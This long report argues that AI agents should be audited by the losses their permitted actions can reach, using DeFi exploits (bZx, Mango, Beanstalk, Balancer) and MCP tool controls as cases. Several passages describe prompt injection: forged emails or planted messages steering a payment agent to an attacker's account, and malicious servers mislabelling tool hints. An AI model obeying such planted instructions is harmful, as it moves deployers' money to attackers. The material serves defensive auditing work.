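# Judging an AI agent's potential for harm by the economic outcomes it can reach

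## What agents are allowed to do, and what an audit of it asks

An AI agent is a large language model that acts through software tools. It may read files, send messages, place orders or move money, and people review few of its steps. Whoever deploys an agent must decide what it may do, and an auditor may have to judge whether those permissions are safe. The auditor can check which of the agent's tools are dangerous, or examine what losses any permitted sequence of actions could cause. The two methods can give very different results, because actions that look harmless individually can cause damage in combination.

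Accountants have long guarded against such combinations. Many costly cases have arisen more recently in decentralized finance, whose services run as programs on blockchains. In these cases, people drained money through operations that the programs allowed.

### How an agent acts, and how people limit it

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as which payment to refund and how much. Ordinary software then parses the call, runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this software the harness.

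The user states a goal, and the agent picks the route. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second also gives the records to the hosted service. Whoever grants the permissions usually does so before anyone knows which route the agent will take.

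An agent's permissions can be set at several levels of detail. The coarsest level controls which tools the agent has, for example whether it has a refund tool. A finer level restricts the arguments the agent can pass to a tool, such as allowing refunds only below a certain amount or only to the card used for the purchase. Permissions can also be set on the account or credential behind the tool, so a key with read-only access to a mailbox cannot be used to send mail, whatever the agent requests.

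In practice, the default is to control which tools the model can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three do this, but none of them, by default, checks the concrete argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. They may check that an amount is a number without checking that the amount is permitted. Stripe's toolkit also has a list of permitted actions and relies on keys with restricted scope, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. Stripe's own servers may add checks that the public code does not show.

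A deployer can add the missing check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists agent products, including Cursor and Claude Code, that have a hook where a policy can run before each call and block it. It also counts LangChain's callback as such a hook, but Mellafe Zuvic treats the callback as a way to observe calls, with no mandatory veto.

### Auditing by tool and auditing by outcome

*AgentLens* (2026) assumes that, before deployment, an auditor can read the agent's source code, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings, and can run the agent in a controlled environment.

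In a tool-by-tool audit, the auditor reviews what each of an agent's functions could do. Functions that seem mild, such as reading a calendar, can stay. The auditor removes dangerous ones, such as deleting a database, or requires human approval for them. This takes little effort because the work grows only with the number of tools, and it catches plain mistakes, such as giving a customer-service agent the power to delete records.

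In an outcome audit, the auditor starts with a loss that must not happen, such as company money reaching an outsider who supplied nothing, and looks for any permitted sequence of tool calls that leads to it. This is hard because an agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, even before counting the different arguments each call can take, and nobody can inspect them one by one.

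The textbook reason for auditing permissions in combination comes from accounting. *Segregation of Duties*, a tip sheet from the Research Foundation for the State University of New York, lists pairs of system roles that one employee should not hold together. An employee who can both add suppliers and approve invoices could set up a fraudulent supplier and approve a payment to it. Another pair lets one person add a "ghost" employee to the payroll, set the salary and divert the pay. The organisation needs somebody in each role, and the danger arises when one person holds both.

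This principle is called separation (or segregation) of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) includes it in its rulebook for federal managers, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO asks managers to consider separating authority over an operation, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. If an office is too small for that, managers design some other control. For the supplier case, RFSUNY's remedy is to have someone who cannot add suppliers review the list of new ones. GAO notes that separation cannot rule out fraud, because two employees may collude.

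An agent might have one function that adds a supplier record and another that approves an invoice. An auditor who checks each tool separately may well pass both, since both are routine in any accounts department. An auditor who checks outcomes would test whether the agent can cause a payment to a supplier that it created itself, and would find that it can. Splitting the two functions between two agents helps only if the agents are independent. If one can instruct the other, or if both act on the same forged email, they can produce the same result as two colluding employees without conspiring.

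Some audits take place after an agent has acted. *Auditable Agents* (2026) examines whether investigators can reconstruct what a deployed agent did, check it against policy and assign responsibility. Such records matter after a loss, but a clean record shows only what the agent has done so far. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluation should cover both observed behaviour and the unauthorized effects the agent could still cause. An outcome audit also has to find harmful effects that no policy forbids.

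### Permission and authority

The supplier case depends on a distinction between what someone may do directly and what they can bring about. The computer scientist Mark Miller gave the standard statement of this distinction in *Robust Composition* (2006). He defines permission as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and authority as all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

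Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and a password file. Bob has no permission to write to the file, but he has permission to send messages to Alice, who has permission to write to it and happens to write whatever Bob asks. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, though no one has broken a rule. The same thing can easily happen in an accounts department. If an agent has no access to the bank but can mark invoices as approved, and a separate program pays all approved invoices every night, the agent has authority to spend the company's money.

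Outsiders can also gain authority through the agent. If an agent acts on instructions in the emails it reads, it is in Alice's position, and anyone who can email it is in Bob's.

*Paradigm Regained*, an earlier paper by Miller and Shapiro, shows how much unnecessary authority ordinary software has. A game of Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive the player's input and perhaps save a file. On the widely used operating systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could have searched the user's email and sold what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. An agent that runs under an employee's login likewise has all of that employee's authority, but it can try a far wider range of actions than Solitaire could.

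How could an auditor establish what authority a program has? Miller orders the possibilities as a chain of sets, each contained in the next:

current permissions ⊆ eventual permissions ⊆ eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

A program's current permissions are trivial to check, but they are an unsafe basis for a verdict because they leave out everything the program can do through others. The auditor needs to know the program's eventual authority. Computing that exactly is infeasible because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. The auditor can instead compute a larger set that contains all of the program's authority, so any outcome outside the set is one the program cannot reach.

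The topology-based bound is the easiest such set to work out. It depends only on which programs can reach which others, and assumes that every program may pass on whatever it can. Relying on it is safe but rules out many harmless arrangements. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it includes what is known about how some of the programs behave, for example that a payment program refuses any account not on a fixed list. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds.

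An auditor can read a short payment program and determine which requests it will refuse, but can't check a language model this way. The cautious approach is therefore to assume that the model might make any call its permissions allow, and to count only the fixed programs around it as safeguards.

Zhou and Zhang use "authority" in a second sense, to mean the scope of what someone is entitled to access and do, which is closer to a mandate. A bookkeeper who could pay a friend's invented invoice has no mandate to do so, but does have the authority in Miller's sense, and that authority determines how much money can go missing.

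### Harm potential, likelihood and intent

Harm potential is the worst loss among the outcomes that an agent can reach. Let R be the set of states that some permitted sequence of actions can produce from the present one, and let L(s) be the loss in state s. Then the harm potential is

H = max L(s), taken over all s in R.

The expected loss weights the loss L(s) from each outcome by that outcome's probability p(s), which gives E = Σ p(s) L(s). Because the probabilities add up to one and only reachable outcomes can occur, E never exceeds H, and it may be far smaller.

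Suppose the accounts agent may approve any number of invoices of up to $5,000 each without review, and the account holds $400,000. Although each approval is small, the harm potential is $400,000, because 80 invoices of $5,000 would empty the account. Switching to a more careful model would make this less likely but would not change the harm potential. If the company instead limits total spending to $10,000 until a person reviews the books, the harm potential before that review falls to $10,000, even with the old model.

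GAO's standards separate the likelihood of an unwanted event from the magnitude of its impact. They also disregard intent, at least for access controls, which have to protect systems against both malice and error. If an agent empties a bank account, the loss is the same whether it misread an instruction, obeyed a forged one or pursued some aim of its own.

Harm potential alone cannot determine whether an agent is worth deploying. Companies employ treasurers, for example, even though a treasurer can do enormous damage. The decision also depends on the likelihood of harm and the value of the work. But estimates of likelihood are based on how the agent behaved in tests, and its next task may not resemble them. An auditor can assess harm potential before anything has gone wrong by examining the agent's permissions and the systems around it.

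### The parts of decentralized finance

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its code. Most decentralized finance (DeFi) runs on the Ethereum blockchain. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) models a contract as a set of public functions that users and other contracts can call. Developers build new services by having contracts call existing ones, a practice known as "money Lego".

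A user acts on the blockchain by sending a transaction, which may set off a long series of calls between contracts. If any condition in the code makes the transaction fail, the blockchain discards all of its effects, leaving the contracts' balances unchanged.

Many exchanges in this field use an automated market maker instead of an order book. This is a contract that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price from its reserves. In the simplest design, each trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pool of 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 10 wrapped bitcoin (a token that stands for bitcoin). The product is 100 and the starting price is one ether per bitcoin. A trader who pays in 10 ether raises that reserve to 20, so the bitcoin reserve must fall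 to 5, and the trader receives 5 bitcoin at an average of two ether each. The pool now holds 20 ether and 5 bitcoin, so its price has risen from one ether per bitcoin to four. Anyone with enough money can move the price of a small pool this way while following the rules.

Lending contracts have no legal recourse against defaulters, so they require collateral worth more than the loan, typically 125% to 150% of it in the systems that Qin and colleagues describe. They value the collateral at a price read from a price oracle, and some contracts have used an automated market maker's pool as the oracle.

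That choice recreates the case of Alice and Bob. A trader has no permission to edit the price in somebody else's contract, but may trade with the pool that the contract takes its price from, and the trade moves that price. Bartoletti and colleagues describe a contract that takes bets on a token's future price and uses a pool as its oracle. A trader with enough capital can push the price and win the bet.

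A user who lacks capital can borrow it through a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction is reversed, including the loan, so the lender can offer its entire pool to a stranger. In 2020 the lending service Aave charged 0.09%, or $900 for the use of $1 million. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September of that year, mostly for ordinary purposes such as profiting from price differences between exchanges. An audit cannot assume that a user's own wealth limits the outcomes the user can reach. Bartoletti and colleagues accordingly give two definitions of the largest loss that an adversary can inflict on a chosen set of contracts, one for an adversary with limited wealth and one for an adversary with unlimited capital.

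Decentralized finance (DeFi) is a good place to test whether an agent's potential for harm can be judged by the economic outcomes it can reach. The rules are public, since the contracts' code defines what they permit. Anyone may call the functions, so asking whether the user is trustworthy makes little sense. A public ledger records the amounts lost. Li, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of DeFi*, could therefore tabulate seven incidents involving flash loans between October 2020 and April 2022, each with a loss of at least $24 million.

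The field's total losses would overstate the case. The largest loss in the same survey, $624 million from the Ronin Bridge in March 2022, involved compromised signing keys. That was a failure to keep intruders out, which a tool-by-tool audit and an outcome audit of legitimate permissions could both miss. The rules that bind a company's agent are also harder to inspect than those of a smart contract. Some are in code, some are in the company's agreement with its bank, and some exist only in the habits of the clerk who answers the agent's emails.

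## Decentralized-finance exploits made from permitted operations

Between February 2020 and November 2025, attackers took money from four DeFi services, one of them twice, largely by calling functions that were open to anyone. These five attacks are often the first examples people give of harmless operations that add up to a theft. Two are weaker examples because the code also contained a mistake.

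Exploits differ in whether the attacker could still have taken the money if every contract had run exactly as its developers intended. If so, the loss came from the way permitted operations combine. If not, an ordinary bug fix would have prevented the loss, so the case only partly supports an argument about composition.

| Case | Operations combined | Assumption that failed | Amount | Possible if the code had run as intended? |
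|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx, 18 February 2020 | Flash loan, token purchases, secured loan | Two exchanges show what collateral is worth | $635,000 | Yes |
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | Futures positions, token purchases, borrowing | A paper profit is good collateral | $110 million | Yes |
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Flash loans, deposits, a vote | Voters have a lasting stake | $182 million | Yes |
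| bZx, 15 February 2020 | Flash loan, secured loan, leveraged bet, token sale | The service rejects bets that begin insolvent | $350,000 | No |
| Balancer, November 2025 | Batches of swaps | Rounding errors stay negligible | $100 million to $129 million | No |

The bZx amounts are the attackers' profits. The others are losses to the services and their users.

### Borrowing against a price that the borrower can move

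bZx was a lending service that also offered margin trading, which means betting with borrowed money. Qin and colleagues reconstructed both attacks on it. In the later one, the attacker took out a flash loan in ether and spent part of it on sUSD, a token designed to be worth one dollar. The first purchases went through the two exchanges that bZx used as its price oracle, and they pushed up the price of sUSD there. The attacker bought more sUSD on a third market, where the price had not yet moved, and deposited all of it with bZx as collateral for a loan of ether. That loan and the unspent part of the flash loan were together enough to repay the flash lender and leave a profit of about $635,000.

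bZx did have a safety margin: borrowers had to post collateral worth one and a half times their loan. But if the oracle overstates the collateral's value by a factor k, a borrower can obtain a loan worth k/1.5 times what the collateral would really fetch. As long as k stays below 1.5, a borrower who walks away from the collateral loses money. In this attack the oracle valued sUSD at about 2.5 times its price elsewhere, so the loan was worth around 1.65 times the collateral. The attacker had no reason to come back for it, and bZx's lenders were roughly 2,700 ether short.

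As a second precaution, the service read prices from two exchanges and used the one less favourable to the borrower. This would have helped if only one price had been wrong, but it also failed because the attacker had moved both.

The attacker could use all of these operations because anyone could. The flash lender lent to anyone who could repay within the transaction, the exchanges sold to anyone who paid, and bZx lent to anyone with enough collateral. Each contract also worked correctly. bZx's designers assumed that lenders could sell the collateral at the price on two exchanges. Whether that was true depended on how much money it took to move two markets outside bZx, which a reviewer could not have learned from bZx's code.

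The attack cost $119 in transaction fees. A failed flash loan cancels everything done with it, so an attacker who got the amounts wrong would have lost little more than those fees.

A much larger attack in October 2022 relied on the same weakness. Mango Markets was a decentralized trading platform that let customers borrow against the value of their open positions. It offered a futures contract with no expiry date on its own token, MNGO. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, the trader Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite sides of that contract. He then bought large quantities of MNGO on three other platforms. The price rose, the account that had bet on a rise showed a huge paper profit, and Eisenberg borrowed against it. He then sold the tokens, which brought the price down, and borrowed against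 the other account as well. He borrowed effectively all the assets on the platform, about $110 million according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

Eisenberg's two positions cancelled each other out, so together they had no profit to lend against. But he could borrow against whichever account was in profit and abandon the other. Mango's designers had assumed that a profit at the current market price was sound collateral, but that price held only while the buying continued.

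The bZx attack happened within one transaction, so anyone reading the blockchain can see all of it. Eisenberg's attack was spread across four platforms. An operator at any of the three outside exchanges would have seen a customer buying a token, and an operator at Mango would have seen a customer borrowing within the limits.

Trading with oneself was more suspect than the other operations. Regulated futures markets generally forbid it because it gives a false impression of demand. A reviewer checking Mango's functions one by one might have objected to it, but a ban would have been hard to enforce because one person could open several accounts.

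### Votes bought with a flash loan

Beanstalk issued a token designed to hold its value at one dollar. Its depositors governed the project by proposing and voting on changes, including ones that moved the project's own funds, and larger deposits carried more votes. An emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to put a proposal into effect one day after its publication.

In April 2022 an attacker published a proposal to transfer the Beanstalk protocol's funds to themselves, then waited the required day. The attacker then took out flash loans worth about $1 billion and deposited the money, which gave them more than two thirds of the votes. Within the same transaction, they approved the proposal, received the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

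The voting rules worked as designed. The designers had assumed that anyone holding two thirds of the votes would have a lasting stake in the project and so would suffer from a bad decision. The attacker held that majority for only one transaction. The one-day delay gave people time to object, but it began when the proposal was published, before the attacker had the votes to pass it.

A tool-by-tool review would have found part of the problem. Any reviewer would have marked the function that executes approved proposals as dangerous, because it can move all of the money, but would probably have accepted the two-thirds majority as an adequate safeguard. Finding the rest required asking how much it would cost to buy a majority for a moment, which depended on how much could be borrowed from other services.

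### Attacks that also needed a defect

In the earlier attack on bZx, on 15 February 2020, the attacker again began with a flash loan in ether. The attacker deposited part of it with Compound, another lending service, as collateral for a loan of wrapped bitcoin, and used another part to place a leveraged bet on bZx that ether would fall against bitcoin. To carry out the bet, bZx bought wrapped bitcoin on the exchange Uniswap, with about three quarters of the money coming from its own lenders. The order was far too large for Uniswap's pool, so bZx paid about three times the market price. The attacker then sold the wrapped bitcoin from Compound into the same pool at the inflated price.

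After repaying the flash loan, the attacker bought small amounts of wrapped bitcoin at normal prices over two days to repay Compound and recover the collateral. The profit was about $350,000.

As with the oracle, the attacker moved a price by going through a service, but this time the service, bZx, had a reason to refuse. The bet was insolvent as soon as it opened, because what bZx had bought was worth less than what it had lent. Qin and colleagues found that bZx's contracts contained a check for this, but the code did not invoke it properly. Had the check worked, it would have cancelled the whole transaction, including the flash loan. The case therefore only partly supports the argument about composition. The safeguard that failed was still a check on an outcome, since it tested whether the position was solvent after the trade.

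Balancer, an exchange, lost far more through an arithmetic error. The affected pools hold several tokens of similar value and issue a pool token, which is a share in everything the pool contains. To price that share, the contract calculates a measure of the pool's total value from its balances. It scales the balances up to a common unit before the calculation and scales the results down afterwards. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) traces the loss to inconsistent rounding between these two conversions, which distorted the price of the pool token.

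The developers knew that the rounding was imprecise, and wrote in a code comment that the error was "expected to be minimal" (Rekt News, *Balancer*). The error was minimal for an ordinary swap, but Balancer also let users carry out many swaps in one batch. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how the attacker designed batches in which the errors pushed down the price of the pool token, then profited by repeatedly trading at the false price.

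Estimates of the loss differ. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) gives more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks, while Barda and colleagues count $128.64 million lost across six in under half an hour. BlockSec's estimate, which includes projects that had copied Balancer's code, is over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered, leaving a loss of around $80 million. DL News reported that one network, Gnosis Chain, changed its own rules to recover $9 million.

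Balancer fails the test because the losses depended on a rounding error that the developers could have corrected. A careful reader might have found the error by studying only the function that contained it. The comment suggests that the developers did notice it but dismissed it because each instance was tiny. They were right about a single swap, but the attacker made money by batching many swaps together.

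Programmers already had a rule of thumb for such cases, to round in favour of the service, but Trail of Bits concluded that this was no longer enough. It recommended that developers write down the properties that must hold whatever users do, and test for violations. One such property might be that trading alone never reduces the assets behind each share. Developers can then audit the system's outcomes by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, to search for sequences that break the property.

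The security firm OpenZeppelin had audited earlier versions of Balancer's code, but Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the firm, state that the flaw was introduced after those audits. An audit covers what a system can do at the time, and changing a few lines afterwards can make outcomes possible that nobody has examined.

Choosing an oracle that outsiders can move is also a mistake, so a sceptic could object that the test is too generous to the first three cases. bZx and Mango could each have avoided their losses by using a better oracle, and in hindsight almost every composition attack has a single fix of this kind. But a reviewer would have had to look in a different place for each kind of mistake. Anyone could have found the wrong rounding by reading Balancer's code. A price oracle may be safe while the pool behind it is large and become unsafe when depositors withdraw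 their money, without any change to the contract that reads it.

### Past takings and reachable losses

The attackers of bZx could have taken more than they did. Qin and colleagues calculated what each attack would have earned if the attacker had followed the same strategy with better-chosen amounts, and checked the results on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time. The 15 February attack could have made $829,500, 2.37 times its actual profit, and the 18 February attack could have made $1.1 million, 1.73 times its actual profit.

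A past loss is therefore not an upper bound on the losses that the same permissions allow. An auditor who had treated bZx's first loss of $350,000 as the worst case would have been wrong within three days. The higher figures are not upper bounds either, because each covers only one strategy and another might have earned more.

They also measure the attacker's profit, while harm potential depends on what the victims lose. On 15 February the attacker gained about 1,194 ether, but bZx's lenders lost about 2,331. Much of the difference stayed in the Uniswap pool, where the attack had moved the price so far from the market price that other traders could make about $286,000 by bringing it back.

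Sometimes an attack shows the maximum that could be taken. Eisenberg borrowed effectively all the assets on Mango, so no cleverer strategy could have taken much more from the platform at that moment. The money a contract holds is a crude upper limit on what anyone can remove from it, and an auditor can look up that amount without knowing of any attack. The limit does not cover losses elsewhere, such as those of people who had bought MNGO at the inflated price.

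### Whether permitted operations are legitimate

Describing such attacks as sequences of legitimate operations assumes that people are allowed to do whatever the code accepts. Eisenberg took this position four days after the attack, when he admitted to it on Twitter, called it a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said his actions were legal. US prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, and a New York jury convicted him on all three counts in April 2024.

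TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that Judge Arun Subramanian set the verdict aside on 23 May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. The law firm WeirFoulds notes that Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Prosecutors cited a Mango user in New York and a technology supplier there that one of the exchanges relied on, but the judge found these links too weak. On these counts, the court found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO, and the ruling left prosecutors free to consider bringing both charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

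The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. That charge required prosecutors to prove a false statement that mattered to the victim's decision. They argued that by using Mango's "borrow" function, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable and free of manipulation. The judge answered that the platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it. Mango had no terms of service and no rule against manipulation. The judge also saw no evidence that borrowing there involved any duty to repay, and thought the function could just as well have been labeled "access collateral".

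Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they accused the judge of ignoring critical evidence. They argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They added that Mango's user guide included instructions for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they had repaid. They also argued that automation made no difference, because banks use software to approve loans too, and people controlled Mango's software and could pause it.

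The user guide is the prosecutors' strongest point because it contradicts the judge's finding that borrowers had no obligations. The comparison with banks is less convincing. An applicant who enters a false income into a bank's software has lied, but Eisenberg entered no false figure. People were actually trading at the price Mango read, although he had caused it. But if he never meant to repay, as prosecutors maintain, he may have deceived the other users about that, regardless of the price.

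The appeal appears to be undecided. Civil suits against Eisenberg by two US financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, also remained open after the ruling, according to CoinGape.

WilmerHale reads the ruling narrowly. What a platform's code allows can help determine what its users may expect of one another, and so whether one of them has committed fraud. It does not settle whether trades on other exchanges were lawful, because the court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market. The firm expects prosecutors to keep struggling when a defendant broke no express rule of the platform, but it expects courts to keep supporting cases against people who create artificial prices.

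A similar argument was less successful in a later case. Prosecutors accused a Maryland cybersecurity consultant of stealing more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports his claim that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that a Manhattan jury later convicted him of fraud and money laundering after deliberating for about two hours. One jury's verdict does not settle the law for other cases, but it shows that defendants cannot count on this defense.

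It is therefore safer to call these operations "permitted" than "legitimate", where "permitted" means only that the code will carry them out. All of Eisenberg's operations were permitted in this sense, including those the court considered manipulation. An outcome audit needs only this narrow sense, because a contract pays out long before a court can decide whether it should have. The law may still deter a human trader or help victims get their money back. It offers much less protection against an AI agent that has misread its instructions or believed a forged email, since the agent may not know it is doing anything wrong.

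### Losses that composition does not explain

The five attacks total about $422 million, even with the highest estimate for Balancer. The 2022 Ronin Bridge theft, which relied on compromised keys, was larger, at $624 million. Two of the largest losses of 2026, at the trading platform Drift and at KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by deposits of ether, also fall outside the pattern. According to accounts of those incidents, the causes were compromised keys, social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) or the way a bridge verified its messages.

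Someone who has stolen the right keys can take the money with an ordinary withdrawal, without combining operations, because the contract accepts the keys no matter who uses them. A bridge between blockchains can also fail in one step. It typically locks assets on one blockchain and releases matching assets on another after verifying a message that confirms the deposit. If it accepts a false message, a single release can be enough to lose the money. In both cases, the failure is in the safeguard around a function that a tool-by-tool review would have flagged, since withdrawals and releases are well known to be dangerous.

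An outcome audit can still help here if the auditor considers what the holder of the keys could do, as well as what a member of the public could do. If a set of keys can release $600 million at once, anyone who holds them, including a thief, could cause a loss of that size. A daily withdrawal limit would reduce the potential loss even if no one can predict how a thief might get the keys. Thefts of this kind are a good reason to limit losses, but they aren't evidence that the danger lies in combinations of permitted operations.

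These five attacks were chosen because they illustrate composition, so they cannot show what share of all DeFi losses composition causes. That share would also depend on which attacks count as composition. Counting only those that would have worked against correctly running code lowers the total for the five from $422 million to about $293 million, and the Balancer attack accounts for nearly all of the difference.

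## Why lists of dangerous tools miss harmful combinations

The later bZx attack used functions that lent money, sold tokens and accepted collateral, all working as their designers intended. Someone listing dangerous operations would have had little reason to include any of them. Companies that deploy AI agents still rely heavily on such lists, which rate tools one at a time even though an agent uses them together.

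### How people control agents tool by tool

A denylist names forbidden tools or commands, and the agent may use everything else. With an allowlist, the software around the agent refuses everything except the tools or commands listed. Suppose an accounts agent is connected to 30 tools. If a denylist blocks three of them, the agent can use the other 27, plus any tool that somebody connects next month. An allowlist of three would limit it to those three, even if the company connects more.

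Some deployers grade tools by risk instead, letting the agent use low-risk tools freely but requiring a person's approval for high-risk ones. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three grades. Low-risk tools only read data or change only the agent's own working notes. Medium-risk tools change the user's data in ways the user can reverse, such as moving a file. High-risk tools do something that is irreversible, is visible to outsiders or transfers value. Two people graded every tool separately, and the higher grade was used when they disagreed. One disagreement was over a function for updating calendar events, because moving an event could move a legal deadline.

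Iyer and Babu's system hides riskier tools until the task requires them and a trusted source, such as the user, authorizes them. An agent summarizing an email therefore isn't shown the tool for sending one.

Information about a tool's risk often comes from whoever wrote the tool. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains its two main parts in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. A client is the program a person uses, such as a chat application or a code editor with a built-in model. A server supplies the tools, and is usually a program the user installs on their own computer. The server describes each tool to the client and may attach four true-or-false hints.

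| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation request if true |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning before the call if true |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
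| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Treat the output as possibly untrustworthy if true |

Under the Model Context Protocol's cautious defaults, a client assumes that a tool without hints can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. But the protocol's maintainers wrote in March 2026 that many servers don't provide hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

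ChatGPT's developer mode is one client that does apply a default. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*, it treats every tool without the read-only hint as one that can make changes, and by default asks for confirmation before using it. The developer can tell it to remember the answer for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI tells developers that the hints help ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex choose when to ask for confirmation, but do not replace the server's own authorization checks.

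A hint is only a claim by the tool's author, so a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were first proposed, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it could not trust. The maintainers left each client to decide how much weight to give the hints. Most clients assume that users trust any server they have installed.

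Even when every hint is honest, tool-by-tool control has weaknesses that better labels for individual tools cannot remove.

### Tools that nobody thought to list

A denylist covers only the dangers its author foresaw. Suppose a company forbids its agent to delete customer records, and the software vendor later adds a function that merges two records and discards one of them. The agent can use the new function because nobody has forbidden it. MCP makes this more likely, since a server's set of tools may change.

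The standard remedy is the principle of fail-safe defaults from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which holds that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. They reasoned that an administrator who forgets to permit something will soon correct the mistake, because a legitimate user will be blocked and complain, but if the administrator forgets to forbid something, nobody is inconvenienced and the gap may stay open until someone exploits it.

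An allowlist follows this principle. The agent in the example could not merge records until someone had considered the new function and added it to the list. MCP's default hints follow similar reasoning, but they lead to a confirmation request instead of a refusal.

An agent restricted to a list of permitted tools will sometimes lack one it needs. To attach a particular file to an email reply, for example, it may first have to search a cloud drive, a step that whoever wrote the list may not have expected. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured this effect with a system that sets permissions for each task and can add more if a new step requires them. In one test, in which attackers tried to mislead the agent, it completed 44.3% of its tasks. When the system could not add permissions, the agent completed 35.8%, less than the 40.1% it completed with no protection.

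Even an allowlist protects against unforeseen tools only if the tool behind each approved name keeps doing the same thing. Willison warns that a server can change what a tool does after the user has approved it. A list that permits the tool by name will then permit the new behaviour too, unless the client detects the change and alerts the user.

### The same tool with different arguments

An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, so any workable allowlist will include one. Li, Cao and Xiao give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named on a bill. An attacker plants a message that leads the agent to pay $100 to someone else. The tool and the amount are what the user wanted, and only the account number is wrong. A list of tool names cannot distinguish the two payments, and neither can a risk grade or a hint, because each describes the tool as a whole.

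To measure how much this matters, Li, Cao and Xiao collected calls that agents had proposed in a simulated bank and other settings, and added some of their own. They labeled 285 of these calls as unauthorized. When their system granted permission by tool name alone, it let through about 89% of them.

That figure makes checks on tool names look worse than they are, because it depends heavily on which calls the researchers added. They deliberately included calls made at the wrong stage of a task and calls that repeated an action the agent had already taken. The system caught 226 of the 285 calls only when it also checked the stage of the task and the number of uses. The check on tool names stopped 31 of the other 59, so it missed nearly half of even these.

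Checking the source of each argument, such as whether the account number was on the bill the user named, stopped another 23. The last five all came from a single task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No check on the number's source could have caught this, because the user supplied it.

Replacing a denylist with an allowlist doesn't help here. The remedy is to check the arguments of each call, which none of the three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited does by default. A group that began reviewing the Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) hints in April 2026 is considering whether to let them vary from one call to the next, according to its charter on the MCP site. The proposals before the group were still drafts when it began.

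### Tools that contain many functions

Some tools accept a whole program as an argument. MCP's specification includes an example of a tool that runs SQL, the usual language for working with databases. The agent supplies the query, which can be anything SQL can express. A deployer who permits this tool so that the agent can look up orders also permits it to change prices or delete the table, unless the database account is restricted. A command line allows even more, and the protocol's maintainers write that a single planted instruction could make an agent with unrestricted access to one leak data.

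Neither kind of list handles such a tool well. An allowlist has one entry for the whole tool, so the deployer must accept or refuse what are effectively hundreds of functions together. A denylist of commands within the tool again depends on its author's foresight, and is harder to complete because a programming language has many ways to write the same operation.

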